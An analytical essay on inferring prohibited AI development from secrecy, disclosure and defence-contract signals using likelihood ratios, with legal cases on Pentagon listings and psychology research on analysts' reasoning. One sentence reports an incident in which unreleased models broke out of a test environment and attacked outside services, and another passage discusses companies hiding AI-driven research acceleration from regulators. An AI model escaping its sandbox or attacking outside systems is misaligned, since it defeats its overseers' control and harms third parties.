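At RAND's two highest security levels, a developer might put its researchers in isolated, shielded buildings, vet them to government standards and restrict their travel. An outside observer could easily mistake such a laboratory for a secret weapons project. The earlier example assumed that 1% of civilian sites had a shielding order. If these precautions spread and that share rose to 10%, the order's likelihood ratio would fall from 30 to 3, and the probability of prohibited work would fall from 61% to about 14%.

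However, secrecy towards local officials may be declining. In *Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?*, Saxena (2026) reported that Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI gave up NDAs with local officials during 2026 after public opposition. Their pledges don't always cover agreements that partners or contractors sign, so the rate of NDAs may fall less than readers of the announcements would expect. If the rate did fall to 20%, an NDA could have a likelihood ratio of up to 5.

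### Kinds of secrecy that may tell more

Honest developers use some kinds of secrecy less often than NDAs. The percentages below are guesses, except for the civilian range in the first row. The last column uses the usual 5% as its starting point.

| What the analyst finds | Civilian projects | Prohibited projects | Likelihood ratio | Probability of prohibited work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some secrecy about the project | 40–80% | 90–100% | 1.1–2.5 | 6–12% |
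| A sharp fall in disclosure within a year | 30% | 50% | 1.7 | 8% |
| Concealment from the developer's own regulators | 2% | 16% | 8 | 30% |
| A large site that is running but unannounced | 2% | 30% | 15 | 44% |
| A false statement about what the site is for | 1% | 25% | 25 | 57% |

A sudden change from openness can have ordinary causes, even though the developer's general culture can't explain it. Wan and colleagues list six companies whose transparency scores fell between 2024 and 2025, with Meta down 29 points and Mistral down 37. Even if the new scoring items caused half of this, sharp falls are common. A developer may have a new competitor or security policy, or it may fear being sued over its training data, since Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion. Most of these explanations would affect several subjects at once, so the change would be more suspicious if a developer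 stopped publishing on only one.

Hiding a site's existence is common at the planning stage. Novaknown's *Amazon Drops Government NDAs After Keeping County Data-Center Talks Secret* (2026) reports that an agreement Amazon signed with Pima County, Arizona, in 2023 barred the county from revealing even that they were talking, subject to public-records law. In Louisiana, officials began signing NDAs about an Applied Digital campus in December 2024, and the state announced the project 17 months later, still about a year before the campus could open. An Oracle executive quoted by Bisnow said almost every new data centre eventually goes through a public process.

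A large site that has been running for a year without any announcement is much stranger than a secret proposal. It could still belong to a government agency doing permitted work, perhaps under a classified military contract, or to a company that thinks obscurity protects it from thieves. The analyst should also check whether the site itself is secret or only its owner's identity. Quartz (2026) describes a company called Willowbend Capital that applied for permits on Google's behalf while Google's name stayed out of the public filings, so neighbours could have known about the site without knowing whose it was.

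The ratio of 15 for an unannounced site assumes that searchers are equally likely to find civilian and prohibited sites. If violators hide their sites better, so that searchers find 80% of the unannounced civilian sites and 40% of the prohibited ones, the ratio falls to 7.5 and the probability that a discovered site is prohibited falls to about 28%.

### Hiding from one's own government

An AI company might also hide its work from regulators. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers a company whose AI systems start improving AI research so quickly that they soon surpass people in every important field. The company might conceal this for fear that the government would shut it down, slow it down or nationalise it. The post rates such a secret as somewhat unlikely but plausible. It adds that AI workers could make the secret easier to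 keep, since a company can monitor everything they do and erase their memories, and needs fewer human employees who might talk.

Concealment from regulators is better evidence of who is responsible for a violation than of whether there is one. A government that breaks an agreement has little need to hide the work from its own regulators, although it may hide it from an independent one. Suppose that 80 of the 100 prohibited projects belong to states and 20 to companies acting alone, and that 5% of the state projects and 60% of the company projects conceal the work from regulators. Finding such concealment raises the probability of a violation by a company acting alone from 1% to about 22%, but that of a state violation only from 4% to about 7%. A rival government that treats the concealment as proof of a state plot would probably accuse the wrong party.

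An innocent explanation is more plausible for deceiving some regulators than others. A company that doesn't tell an environmental agency about its diesel generators may be breaking the law, but the generators have nothing to do with what it trains. There are fewer innocent explanations for concealing a model's abilities from the agency that tests for dangerous abilities.

### Silence and lies

False statements are potentially the strongest sign in the table, because an honest developer can usually protect a secret by saying nothing. A listed company that misleads its investors can face lawsuits and fines, so it has good reason to decline to comment rather than lie. A state project may not face that risk, and it may need a cover story to explain why it's buying so many chips.

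A lie's value as evidence depends on its subject. A buyer may lie about its identity to keep the price of land down, and a spokesman may repeat something false that his employer told him. Neither is strong evidence of what the site is for. Even a lie about the site's purpose could protect confidential work that the agreement permits. If such cover stories were common enough to raise the civilian rate from 1% to 5%, the likelihood ratio would fall from 25 to 5, and the probability from 57% to about 21%.

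An analyst can treat a false statement about a site as a sign of intent only after establishing that it is false, which usually takes independent evidence about the site. That evidence may already show what the work is. If a leaked contract proves that a "weather forecasting centre" trains targeting software, the contract is enough to judge the intent, and the lie adds almost nothing.

### The missing fission papers

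The best-known case of someone reading secrecy correctly is that of Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist who had helped discover in 1940 that uranium atoms sometimes split without being struck by a neutron. In 1942, while serving in the armed forces, he looked through foreign journals for new work on nuclear fission. According to Linda Hall Library's *Georgy Flyorov* (2026), he found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published on the subject for two years. He wrote to Stalin that both the Germans and the Anglo-Americans must be working on a bomb, and urged him to start a Soviet project.

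The silence was informative because physicists had been publishing so much, including about a hundred papers on fission in 1939 alone. Maslov (1941), in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR*, drew on numerous recent papers, most of them foreign, to argue that a chain reaction was possible. Soviet readers could learn the state of the field from a library, so they could also notice when the papers stopped.

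A simple model shows how much the earlier rate of publication matters. Suppose that, in normal times, an average of *n* papers on a subject would appear at random in the journals that an analyst can get. The probability of seeing none by chance is then e^(−*n*). Suppose also that a secret bomb project would stop all the papers 90% of the time, and that without one, something innocent would stop them 5% of the time. Then

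likelihood ratio of silence = (0.90 + 0.10·e^(−*n*)) / (0.05 + 0.95·e^(−*n*)).

| Papers expected in normal times (*n*) | Chance of silence without a secret project | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a secret project, from 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 18 | 49% |
| 3 | 10% | 9.3 | 33% |
| 1 | 40% | 2.3 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 83% | 1.2 | 6% |

In the first row, chance can't explain the silence, and only the 5% allowed for innocent causes limits the ratio. There were many such causes during the war. Physicists had moved to radar and other military work, and foreign journals may have arrived late or not at all. Flyorov could have tested these explanations by checking whether papers on other parts of nuclear physics were still appearing.

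The lack of any American response to Flyorov's own discovery is also said to have contributed to Soviet suspicion. This was weaker evidence because, as the history blog JF Ptak Science Books points out, Stalin's August 1939 pact with Hitler gave Americans another reason not to respond.

Flyorov was right about the British and the Americans but largely wrong about the Germans. Germany had a uranium project, but by early 1942 its army had concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and the remaining work was mostly aimed at a reactor. Silence could be evidence that a government thought fission worth hiding, but not of how close that government was to a weapon or whether it was still trying to build one.

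Stalin probably also learned less from his letter than the story suggests. Högselius and Klüppelberg write in *Bomb Geographies* that Soviet intelligence had uncovered the British and American efforts shortly after the German invasion of June 1941. Anyone who had read the intelligence reports would have expected the papers to be missing, so their absence had a likelihood ratio close to 1. According to the Wilson Center's introduction to a wartime letter by Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet bomb project, both Soviet scientists and intelligence reports prompted Stalin to start a small programme in late 1942 or early 1943.

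An analyst who tried Flyorov's method on AI would face two problems. First, many developers publish little about their most valuable methods, so on many subjects the analyst would be near the bottom of the table, where silence is normal. Second, innocent reasons for silence are much more common than in 1942, when no company had a fission product to protect. If 60% of honest developers would go silent for commercial reasons alone, the likelihood ratio of silence could not exceed about 1.7, however much they had published before.

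The method might still work on developers that remain unusually open. For example, if DeepSeek stopped releasing its models, that would be more informative than if a company that had never released any kept its own private. Even then, DeepSeek might simply have decided to charge for them.

### Openness as evidence of innocence

A developer can be open about one thing and secretive about another, so it would also be a mistake to trust any developer that seems open. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba were among the most influential developers of open models, yet they averaged only 30 in the index by Wan and colleagues. Anyone could download their models without learning much about how the companies had made them or what else they were training.

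Michigan Public reported that officials in West Feliciana Parish, Louisiana, negotiated a $10 billion data centre without NDAs and posted the agreements on water, power and land online. This openness is good evidence about the deal, because it makes a hidden owner or an undeclared power line less likely, but it is almost no help in judging what programs will run there.

A developer can also publish some models and withhold its best ones, so a list of its public products may be incomplete. IFP warns that automating AI research could widen the gap between the models a company uses internally and those it offers to the public. It also describes a July 2026 incident in which unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked outside services.

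Suppose that 90% of civilian frontier developers offer at least one model to the public, and 80% of violators do so as cover or to earn money. Finding a public model then has a likelihood ratio of 0.89 and lowers the probability of prohibited work only from 5% to about 4.5%. A developer would give much stronger reassurance by letting outsiders account for nearly all of its computing time. If 10% of civilian developers would do that and only 0.5% of violators could do it without being caught, the ratio would be 0.05 and the probability would fall to about 0.3%. A developer's failure to offer such an account would mean little, since 90% of civilian developers wouldn't offer one either.

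Outsiders could make a rough check for hidden AI work by comparing the number of chips a company has with the number it needs to serve its customers. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* suggests that a large surplus might reveal such work, but that the comparison would probably be very hard. Outsiders would need to know how much the public uses each model and how much computation each answer takes. A company with secret advances could also serve its customers with small, efficient models and use the chips it saved for its hidden work.

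## What defence ties show

Outsiders usually can't tell what a company does with its spare chips, but they can often find out whom it works for. Governments publish many of their contracts, and companies like to announce prestigious customers. A developer that sells to an army seems more likely to be doing forbidden work than one that sells only to banks and shops. How much more likely depends on how many rule-abiding developers also sell to armies.

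### How common the ties are

By July 2025, four of the five leading American developers considered earlier had direct contracts with the Pentagon. OpenAI received one worth up to $200 million in June, and Anthropic, Google and xAI received contracts with the same ceiling in July. Meta had a looser tie, having already opened its Llama models to American defence agencies and their contractors.

If none of the five companies was doing work that the rules forbid, the civilian rate for a direct contract is 80%, and the likelihood ratio for having one can't exceed 1.25. But five companies are a tiny sample. Even if the true rate were only 34%, four or more companies in a random sample of five would have contracts about one time in twenty. The likelihood ratio could then be as high as about 2.9, which would raise the probability of prohibited work from 5% to about 13%.

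A later dispute over one of these contracts is better evidence than the contracts. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk". A California judge ruled for Anthropic in March, but a federal appeals court in Washington declined in April to block the label for the time being, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026). A refusal that risks losing a large customer is hard to fake, so it is closer than a promise to what Jervis called an index. But it is evidence only about Anthropic and those two uses.

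The most detailed public count for China comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, published in 2023 and 2024. They found the notices with keyword searches and a language model, and checked some of the model's work by hand. They used a broad definition of "AI-related" that includes vision models, autonomous vehicles, logistics systems and virtual-reality platforms.

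Of the 3,789 organisations that bid for these contracts, 1,560 won at least one. The researchers looked closely at the 338 that won two or more. Close to three-quarters of these were "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies that don't report any state ownership. They won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned companies or the research institutions. However, 11 of the 15 biggest suppliers were state-owned companies or defence-linked institutions. Most contracts were small, and the 2,090 with a published value averaged about $256,000.

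The three-quarters figure is the share of repeat suppliers that are nontraditional, but an analyst needs the share of ordinary AI companies that are suppliers. The study can't provide that because it started from the contracts. If China had 5,000 AI companies and 1,100 of them had won contracts, the civilian rate would be about 22%, and the likelihood ratio for a PLA contract would be at most about 4.5.

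The real rate may well be higher than 22%, because McFaul and colleagues had no access to classified contracts and were missing some public notices from early 2023. The 22% also isn't comparable with the American 80%, which describes a handful of market leaders.

### Military work that the rules permit

A military contract is excellent evidence of military use, but an international agreement may allow most military uses. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, for example, limits training runs regardless of who orders them and lets armed forces keep declared clusters. A contract to run a finished model for an army would not breach it.

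Suppose an agreement permits AI for supply and maintenance but prohibits some weapons work. Of 1,000 developers, 50 do prohibited work, 150 do only permitted military work and 800 have no military customers. An analyst can find a defence contract for all 150 in the permitted group and for 45 of the 50 doing prohibited work. Finding a contract raises the probability that a developer does military work from 20% to 100%. It raises the probability of prohibited work only from 5% to 23%, because 150 of the 195 developers with contracts do only permitted work.

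If 600 developers did permitted military work instead of 150, the same contract would raise the probability of prohibited work only to 7%. An army contract therefore becomes weaker evidence of prohibited work as AI spreads through ordinary military administration. This is an effect of what Vaynman and Volpe call integration, and it would occur even if no violator tried to hide.

### The Xiaomi ruling

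American courts have had to decide how much defence ties prove, because the Pentagon publishes a list of "Chinese military companies". The most instructive case is *Xiaomi Corporation v. Department of Defense* (2021), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. The Pentagon listed Xiaomi, then the world's third-largest smartphone maker, in January 2021. The listing barred Americans from holding Xiaomi's shares, and the company lost about $10 billion in market value within five weeks.

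The Pentagon explained its decision in a two-page memo that cited two facts from Xiaomi's annual report. The company was investing heavily in 5G mobile networks and AI, which the Pentagon considered essential to modern military operations, and its founder, Lei Jun, had received an award as an "Outstanding Builder of Socialism with Chinese Characteristics". The memo attributed the award to a ministry that helps manage military-civil fusion, China's policy of getting civilian companies to support the armed forces.

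Judge Rudolph Contreras suspended the listing in March 2021. He found that the memo misquoted the law and never explained how the two facts led to its conclusion. The law covered companies that the PLA or a ministry owned or controlled, or that were "affiliated" with them. The Pentagon wanted "affiliated" to include companies with a common purpose. Contreras held that the word required effective control by another body or common ownership with it, and he found no sign of either.

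He also thought the evidence was too weak. Xiaomi's main competitors sold phones with 5G and AI too, and a phone maker needed these technologies to stay in business. If their military uses were enough to justify a listing, the Pentagon could list any Chinese company with dual-use technology, and perhaps American companies with Chinese subsidiaries. More than 500 entrepreneurs had received the award since 2004, including the heads of an infant-formula company and a chilli-sauce brand. A local district had nominated Lei, and officials from several ministries had chosen him.

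Contreras was applying administrative law, but much of this argument concerns the denominator of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the same evidence if no army controls the company. Nearly every phone maker invests in 5G and AI, whether or not an army controls it, so the ratio for that investment is close to 1.

The award is harder to assess. The chilli-sauce maker's award shows that civilians can win it, but not that they win it as often as military-linked companies do, and 500 awards is a small number in a country with millions of businesses. The right comparison is among large technology companies. If 10% of the civilian ones and 15% of the military-linked ones had a founder with the award, the ratio would be 1.5, which would raise a 5% probability of a military link to about 7%. The Pentagon's lawyers argued that the two facts together were adequate, but the other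 fact has a ratio close to 1, so the combined ratio would still be about 1.5.

The Pentagon didn't appeal, and it agreed to a final order cancelling the listing, according to the law firm Barnes Richardson.

### What later courts accepted

The Pentagon's current list is based on Section 1260H of the defence act for 2021, which has wider criteria than the law in the Xiaomi case. In June 2026 the Pentagon added 65 companies and subsidiaries, including Alibaba and Baidu (Holland & Knight, 2026). In three rulings on listed companies in August 2026, the courts did not treat the evidence in the same way.

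A judge suspended the Pentagon's listing of WuXi AppTec, a pharmaceutical services company, because the Pentagon had its facts wrong. According to Ropes & Gray (2026), the Pentagon claimed that a state-owned aviation group held 5.32% of WuXi. That figure was actually the share of an investment fund's money that was in WuXi stock, which came to about $200,000, or roughly 0.001% of the company. The supposed link to the PLA was a drug study that a European company ran at a military hospital, using a WuXi subsidiary as an outside laboratory.

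The drone maker DJI did worse in court than Xiaomi, although the evidence against it looks weaker than Xiaomi's award. China's main planning agency had named DJI a National Enterprise Technology Center, a title that 1,636 centres held. In *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), the D.C. Circuit accepted the title as adequate evidence that DJI was receiving state assistance. DJI objected that Volkswagen, Nissan and Nokia Bell had the same title but were not on the Pentagon's list. The court replied that the Pentagon need not investigate every similar company before listing one.

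This makes sense because the two cases concerned different hypotheses. In 2021 the Pentagon had to show something like military control of Xiaomi, and an award is poor evidence of that. For DJI, the disputed point was whether it knowingly received help through a science programme that China's military planners had started. The title brings tax breaks and subsidies, so it is strong evidence of such help, but it is still weak evidence of military work, for the reason DJI gave about Volkswagen. The evidence was no more diagnostic of military work in the second case, but the law behind the newer list required a fact that was easier to prove.

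The judges sent back a second finding, that DJI "contributes" to China's defence industry, because the Pentagon had blacked out its whole explanation and the lower court had supplied its own reasons. According to DroneXL's *DJI loses Pentagon lawsuit* (2025), one of those reasons was that DJI's technology had substantial military applications, whatever the company's policies said, which resembles the 5G argument. The judges did not decide whether that is enough to support the finding.

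Four days later, the same court, the D.C. Circuit, ruled for Hesai, a maker of laser sensors, in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), without assessing the evidence against the company. It held that the Pentagon should have shown Hesai the unclassified material and let it respond before relisting it. That procedure would probably have caught the mistake about WuXi's shares.

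An analyst who finds a company on the list should therefore look up why it was listed. The listing rests on ties the analyst may already have counted, so adding it as a separate sign would count the same evidence twice.

### Grading ties by how specific they are

These cases suggest grading defence ties the way the IAEA's experts grade nuclear equipment, with a tie counting for more when it has fewer other explanations. The percentages below are guesses for an agreement that permits general military services but forbids some weapons work. The last column uses the usual starting probability of 5%.

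| Tie | Developers obeying the rules | Violators | Likelihood ratio | Probability of prohibited work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A state investor, award or title | 60% | 70% | 1.2 | 6% |
| A contract for general services, such as office software | 30% | 50% | 1.7 | 8% |
| Repeated contact with a military unit, subject unknown | 10% | 30% | 3 | 14% |
| A contract for a military system with a vague description | 5% | 30% | 6 | 24% |
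| A contract that names a forbidden function | 0.2% | 10% | 50 | 72% |

State investors are common. WireScreen (2026), which sells data on Chinese companies, traced the shareholders of five AI start-ups and found that all five had money from founders, technology companies and the state. State investment therefore doesn't help distinguish between these companies.

A shared research funder is slightly more specific evidence. Seyfferth (2026), summarising a Bloomberg report, writes that four founders of the Chinese developer Zhipu worked on a project partly funded by an institute that MI5, Britain's security service, considers close to Chinese intelligence. But a funder may pay for many unrelated projects, so the analyst would need to know what this project was for.

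An analyst shouldn't multiply the likelihood ratios of weak ties such as a state investor, a title and an award, because a large Chinese technology company is likely to get all three just by being successful.

Even a contract in the bottom row has innocent explanations. An official may have exaggerated what the system would do, a translator may have made a mistake, or the supplier may have delivered a permitted version. Failing to find such a contract is also only weak evidence of harmless intent, as with the intercepted documents considered earlier.

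It can be difficult to match a supplier to a function using public records. McFaul and colleagues note that requests for bids contain more detail about the technology than award notices do. But requests are issued before a winner is chosen, so the analyst often has to find both the request and the award notice that names the winner to place a company in the bottom row.

### The November 2026 House report

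On November 20, 2026, the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report, mainly about American companies that build Chinese models into their products, such as Airbnb and DoorDash. The report also includes evidence of Chinese military interest in commercial AI, citing military purchasing notices and devoting an annex to Zhipu's dealings with the PLA's Cyberspace Force. The table below draws on the account in IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) and applies the grades above.

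| What the committees describe | Date | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu's models for a military office network | October 2024 | General services |
| Servers that can run DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen for a "command information system" | January 2026 | Vague military system |
| Four model families for writing software and building AI agents on an isolated network | May 2026 | General services |
| DeepSeek or Qwen to help with medical records and clinical decisions | July 2026 | General services |
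| DeepSeek for a cyber training range, to support "intelligent attack" | July 2026 | Names a function, which the rules may or may not forbid |
| Visits to Zhipu's headquarters by people linked to a cyber intelligence unit | Most recently August 2026 | Contact, subject unknown |

Three of the six items suggest only that the PLA wants the same kinds of software as civilian offices and hospitals. The most specific item is the cyber range, a practice network, whose notice also mentions "intelligent penetration". Armies preparing real attacks would want such a tool, but so would armies training their defenders, who need a realistic attacker to practise against. If 40% of armies preparing attacks and 20% of those training defenders would publish a notice like this, it would double the odds that the work is forbidden under a rule against AI-run cyberattacks. It would be almost no evidence of a violation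 under the training limits of Scher and colleagues, because running DeepSeek on a range doesn't require a large training run. The committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used the model.

The number of notices also matters. McFaul and colleagues found 2,857 AI-related awards in two years. If one notice in a thousand described an ordinary exercise in alarming language, a search through that many would turn up about three. The committees were also not neutral. Both chairmen had already urged the Pentagon to list DeepSeek as a Chinese military company, according to their April announcement, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026). This doesn't make the notices false, but it makes the report likelier to feature the most suspicious ones.

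All of the notices are also better evidence about the PLA than about the developers. DeepSeek and Qwen are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without telling the developer. Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had not paid or made a commercial agreement with any Chinese developer, and the PLA could use the same models on the same terms. DeepSeek would have published its model whether or not an army wanted it, so a notice that names the model has a likelihood ratio close to 1 for what DeepSeek itself is doing.

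The visits to Zhipu are different because they involve the company. The committees identified the visitors as associated with the 1st Bureau of the Cyberspace Force, whose work they understood to include cyber espionage and electronic warfare. They had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company. American intelligence agencies generally use that phrase for information that is plausible and credibly sourced but not well corroborated.

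That confidence covers only the existence of a channel, not its purpose. Suppose such visits would occur 80% of the time if Zhipu were helping the bureau with forbidden work, 50% of the time if it were selling the bureau permitted software, and 1% of the time if they had no dealings. The visits would then be very strong evidence of some dealings, but would favour forbidden work over permitted sales by only 1.6 to 1. The PLA had already asked for Zhipu's models in 2024, which makes a sales visit more plausible. But an espionage bureau is an unusual customer for office software, and according to the House Homeland Security Committee, the US standards agency NIST rated Zhipu's latest model the most capable open-weight model for cyber work.

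IANS quotes no response from Zhipu or the Chinese government to the report. When the US Commerce Department restricted exports to Zhipu in January 2025, accusing it of helping to modernise China's military, the company said the decision had no factual basis. A guilty company would probably have said the same, so the denial has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

The report also has a classified annex, so the committees may have stronger evidence than they have published. Outsiders can't give the annex any weight until they know what it contains. DJI's judges had the same problem with the Pentagon's blacked-out pages. A public contract with the bureau that specified changes to a model for a forbidden use would move Zhipu into the bottom row. A maintenance contract for the 2024 office network would instead make the visits look routine.

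## How well people judge the diagnostic value of evidence

An analyst who reads about military visits to Zhipu can easily imagine a secret project behind them. It takes more effort to ask how often a company with only permitted business would get such visits, and the analyst can't calculate a likelihood ratio without that figure. Psychologists have studied since the 1970s whether people look for this kind of figure. A smaller group of researchers has tested whether ACH improves intelligence analysts' judgments.

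### The pot and the two islands

In 1979 the psychologists Michael Doherty, Clifford Mynatt, Ryan Tweney and Michael Schiavo gave people two facts and two hypotheses, and let them look up two of the four probabilities linking the facts to the hypotheses. Most people chose two that could not be combined into a likelihood ratio, and drew a conclusion anyway. The researchers called this pseudodiagnosticity.

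Doherty, Schiavo and colleagues (1981), in *The influence of feedback and diagnostic data on pseudodiagnosticity*, repeated the experiment with 167 students. Each student imagined being a diver who has found a pot with a wide mouth and a curved handle. It comes from either Coral Island or Shell Island, with equal probability at the start. The diver can phone the islands' museums, and each call reveals what percentage of one island's pots have one of the features. The first problem used these figures, which stickers hid from the students:

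| Feature | Coral Island | Shell Island | Likelihood ratio in favour of Shell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide mouth | 61% | 66% | 1.08 |
| Curved handle | 52% | 58% | 1.12 |

A student who uses both calls on Coral Island learns that most of its pots have a wide mouth and most have a curved handle, so the pot seems to fit. But both features are slightly more common on Shell Island, so the pot is more likely to come from Shell Island, with a probability of about 55% if the features are independent. If the student had asked both museums about the same feature, the answers would have pointed to Shell Island, though with a probability of only 52% or 53%.

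The students solved four such problems and, after each one, saw which island was more likely. In the control group, 20% asked both museums about the same feature on the first problem and 33% did on the last. Feedback sometimes made things worse, because a student who had phoned only Shell Island could name the right island by luck. On the third problem, 41 control students chose an uninformative pair and still got the right answer, and all 41 chose an uninformative pair again on the fourth.

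The researchers made a second group open one more sticker after each answer, so that every student saw both islands' figures for at least one feature. The share who made the right comparison unprompted rose from 26% to 71%. People can evidently learn to compare once they are shown the missing number. But of the 68 students across both groups who ended with a sound strategy, only 26 could explain it.

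In 1983 Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth-Marom called the habit of ignoring the alternative hypothesis a "powerful metabias". But Crupi, Tentori and Lombardi (2009), in *Pseudodiagnosticity Revisited*, argue that the usual choice in these experiments may be a sensible way to search. Suppose the diver knows that 80% of Coral pots have a wide mouth and has one call left, and that every unknown percentage is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 and is unrelated to the others. Without calling anyone, the diver would name the right island about 62% of the time. Asking Shell Island about wide mouths raises this to 63%, while asking Coral Island about curved handles raises it to 68%. The second Coral figure is useful even without the matching figure for Shell Island, because the diver can compare it with the 50% expected there.

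If the first figure is 35% instead of 80%, the same calculation favours asking how common wide mouths are on Shell Island. Crupi and colleagues note that most people made the equivalent choice in an experiment that started from 35%. So the participants may have searched better than the researchers thought.

This defence is weaker for an analyst who studies AI sites, because civilian and prohibited projects need the same chips and power lines. A sign that is common in one group is therefore usually common in the other. The analyst learns almost nothing from a second sign that fits prohibited work until somebody checks how many civilian sites have it.

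The way a manager words a question may also affect how well an analyst searches for evidence. According to *Relevance-driven information search in "pseudodiagnostic" reasoning* (2012), past research suggests that people compare hypotheses more readily when choosing between two courses of action than when working out which hypothesis is true. An analyst might therefore search better when asked "Should we ask for an inspection?" than when asked "What is this building for?"

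### Irrelevant details

People may give good evidence too little weight when it is mixed with worthless evidence. In 1981, Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley asked people to predict a student's grades from the number of hours the student studied each week. People who read only "3 hours" or "31 hours" made confident predictions. Others also read details that other people had judged useless, such as how many plants the student kept, and their predictions were closer to the average. Psychologists call this the dilution effect.

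An irrelevant detail has a likelihood ratio of 1, so multiplying the odds by it changes nothing. The experiments suggest that people do something closer to averaging. In Turing's units, the shielding order from the first example is worth 14.8 decibans and the fence 0.23. An analyst who adds them gets a 62.5% probability of prohibited work, while one who averages them gets about 23%. Averaging therefore makes the site look much more innocent with the fence than with the shielding order alone.

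In *Accountability*, Tetlock and Boettger (1989) tested whether people judge evidence better when they have to explain their judgments. They told half of their 160 students that their answers were confidential and the other half that they would have a taped interview about how they had formed their impressions. The table gives the average distance between the predicted grade and 3.0, the average grade, which students were told to predict if they had no useful information.

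| What the students read | Answers confidential | Interview expected |
|---|---|---|
| Study hours only | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Study hours and irrelevant details | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Study hours and further relevant details | 0.67 | 0.78 |

Students who expected an interview responded more strongly to all the information, including the irrelevant details. One reasoned that an occasional tennis player must have a lot of energy and would therefore get good grades. Another took cheerfulness as a sign of superficiality. A second scenario, about a psychotherapy patient, produced the same pattern. An intelligence agency that makes analysts justify their conclusions may therefore lead them to use good evidence more carefully but also to read more into worthless evidence.

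Not everyone thinks dilution is a failure of reasoning. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* attributes part of it to the normal assumption that people mention things because they matter. An analyst who receives a file from a colleague could easily make the same assumption. But Tetlock and Boettger point out that the effect also occurs when people judge which urn a set of balls came from, where anyone can calculate the right answer.

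Peters and Rothbart conclude in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect* that an irrelevant detail weakens a prediction when it makes the person seem less typical of the category. A detail that fits the stereotype can strengthen the prediction instead. Guard dogs might therefore make a suspected weapons site seem more suspicious, and a crèche might make it seem less so, even if each were as common at civilian sites as at weapons sites. McHugh and Igou (2025) also report a dilution effect in judgements of moral character in *The Moral Dilution Effect*.

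### Fifty analysts and four tribes

ACH should help with both problems, since it makes analysts compare each sign across all the hypotheses and set the useless signs aside. In an early test in 2008, Paul Lehner and colleagues gave people evidence in stages, with the first items favouring one hypothesis and later items favouring another. ACH made people without analytic experience less inclined to read new evidence as support for their first choice. It did not have that effect on experienced analysts, who showed less of this bias to begin with. The experiment had only 24 participants, and Dhami, Belton and Mandel note in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (2019) that some people in the comparison group already knew ACH.

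The most informative test, reported in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018), involved 50 British intelligence analysts with an average of 14 months' experience. A randomly chosen half took their agency's ACH training and then used the method, while the rest worked however they liked.

The analysts had to judge which of four tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population, how common 12 traits were in each tribe, and which of those traits the man had. For example, he was under 40, like 90% of the Conda and Dengo but only 10% of the Acanda and Bango. The third column below gives the correct probabilities, calculated with Bayes' theorem on the assumption that the traits are independent within each tribe. The last column shows how many minuses each tribe gets if an analyst marks one for each of the man's traits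 that less than half of the tribe has.

| Tribe | Share of population | Correct probability | Minuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 8% | 5 |
| Bango | 20% | 15% | 5 |
| Conda | 30% | 46% | 5 |
| Dengo | 45% | 31% | 7 |

The ACH group's probabilities were off by 26 percentage points on average and the other group's by 21. This difference could be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from 2 points in ACH's favour to 11 points against it. The result is better evidence that ACH didn't help much than that it made the probabilities less accurate.

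Neither group did well, and the average analyst would have been more accurate without reading about the man. An analyst who wrote 25% for every tribe would have been off by 13.5 points, and one who copied the population shares would have been off by 9.5. Random numbers would have been off by 33 points.

ACH did help the analysts see which traits were useful. Mandel and colleagues compared each analyst's usefulness ratings with a mathematical measure of how much each trait helps identify the tribe. The average correlation was 0.68 in the ACH group and 0.17 in the other group. This is the best experimental support for sorting signs by diagnostic value. But the ACH users with better ratings were hardly more accurate than the rest, whereas analysts in the other group with better ratings tended to make smaller errors.

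Dhami and colleagues looked for an explanation in the written work of the same 50 analysts, so their study isn't an independent confirmation. Only 3 of the 25 ACH users took the population shares into account, compared with 13 of the 25 others. Only 5 of the ACH users followed the instruction to rank the tribes by the evidence against them, and most of the rest also counted the evidence in favour. Nine ACH users and 8 of the other analysts picked the right tribe.

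Twenty of the 25 ACH users ended with two or more tribes tied, compared with 3 of the 16 others who ranked all four. This may be because counting minuses, as in the last column of the table, leaves the Acanda, Bango and Conda tied and rejects the Dengo, the second most probable tribe. Giving two minuses to a trait with a 10% chance doesn't help, because the totals become 7, 7, 7 and 9. An analyst who followed the procedure without error could not have found the right answer with either set of marks.

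### Informants of uncertain reliability

Intelligence analysts seldom get exact percentages, so Karvetski and Mandel (2020) used vaguer evidence in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*. They recruited 227 Canadian graduates, not analysts, and asked whether suspects in six graffiti cases were gang members or street artists. Each case had a background check that called one answer "likely" or "highly likely", and two informants with standard intelligence grades, such as "fairly reliable" and "possibly true". They first asked what probability each person attached to these phrases, so they could calculate what that person ought to conclude.

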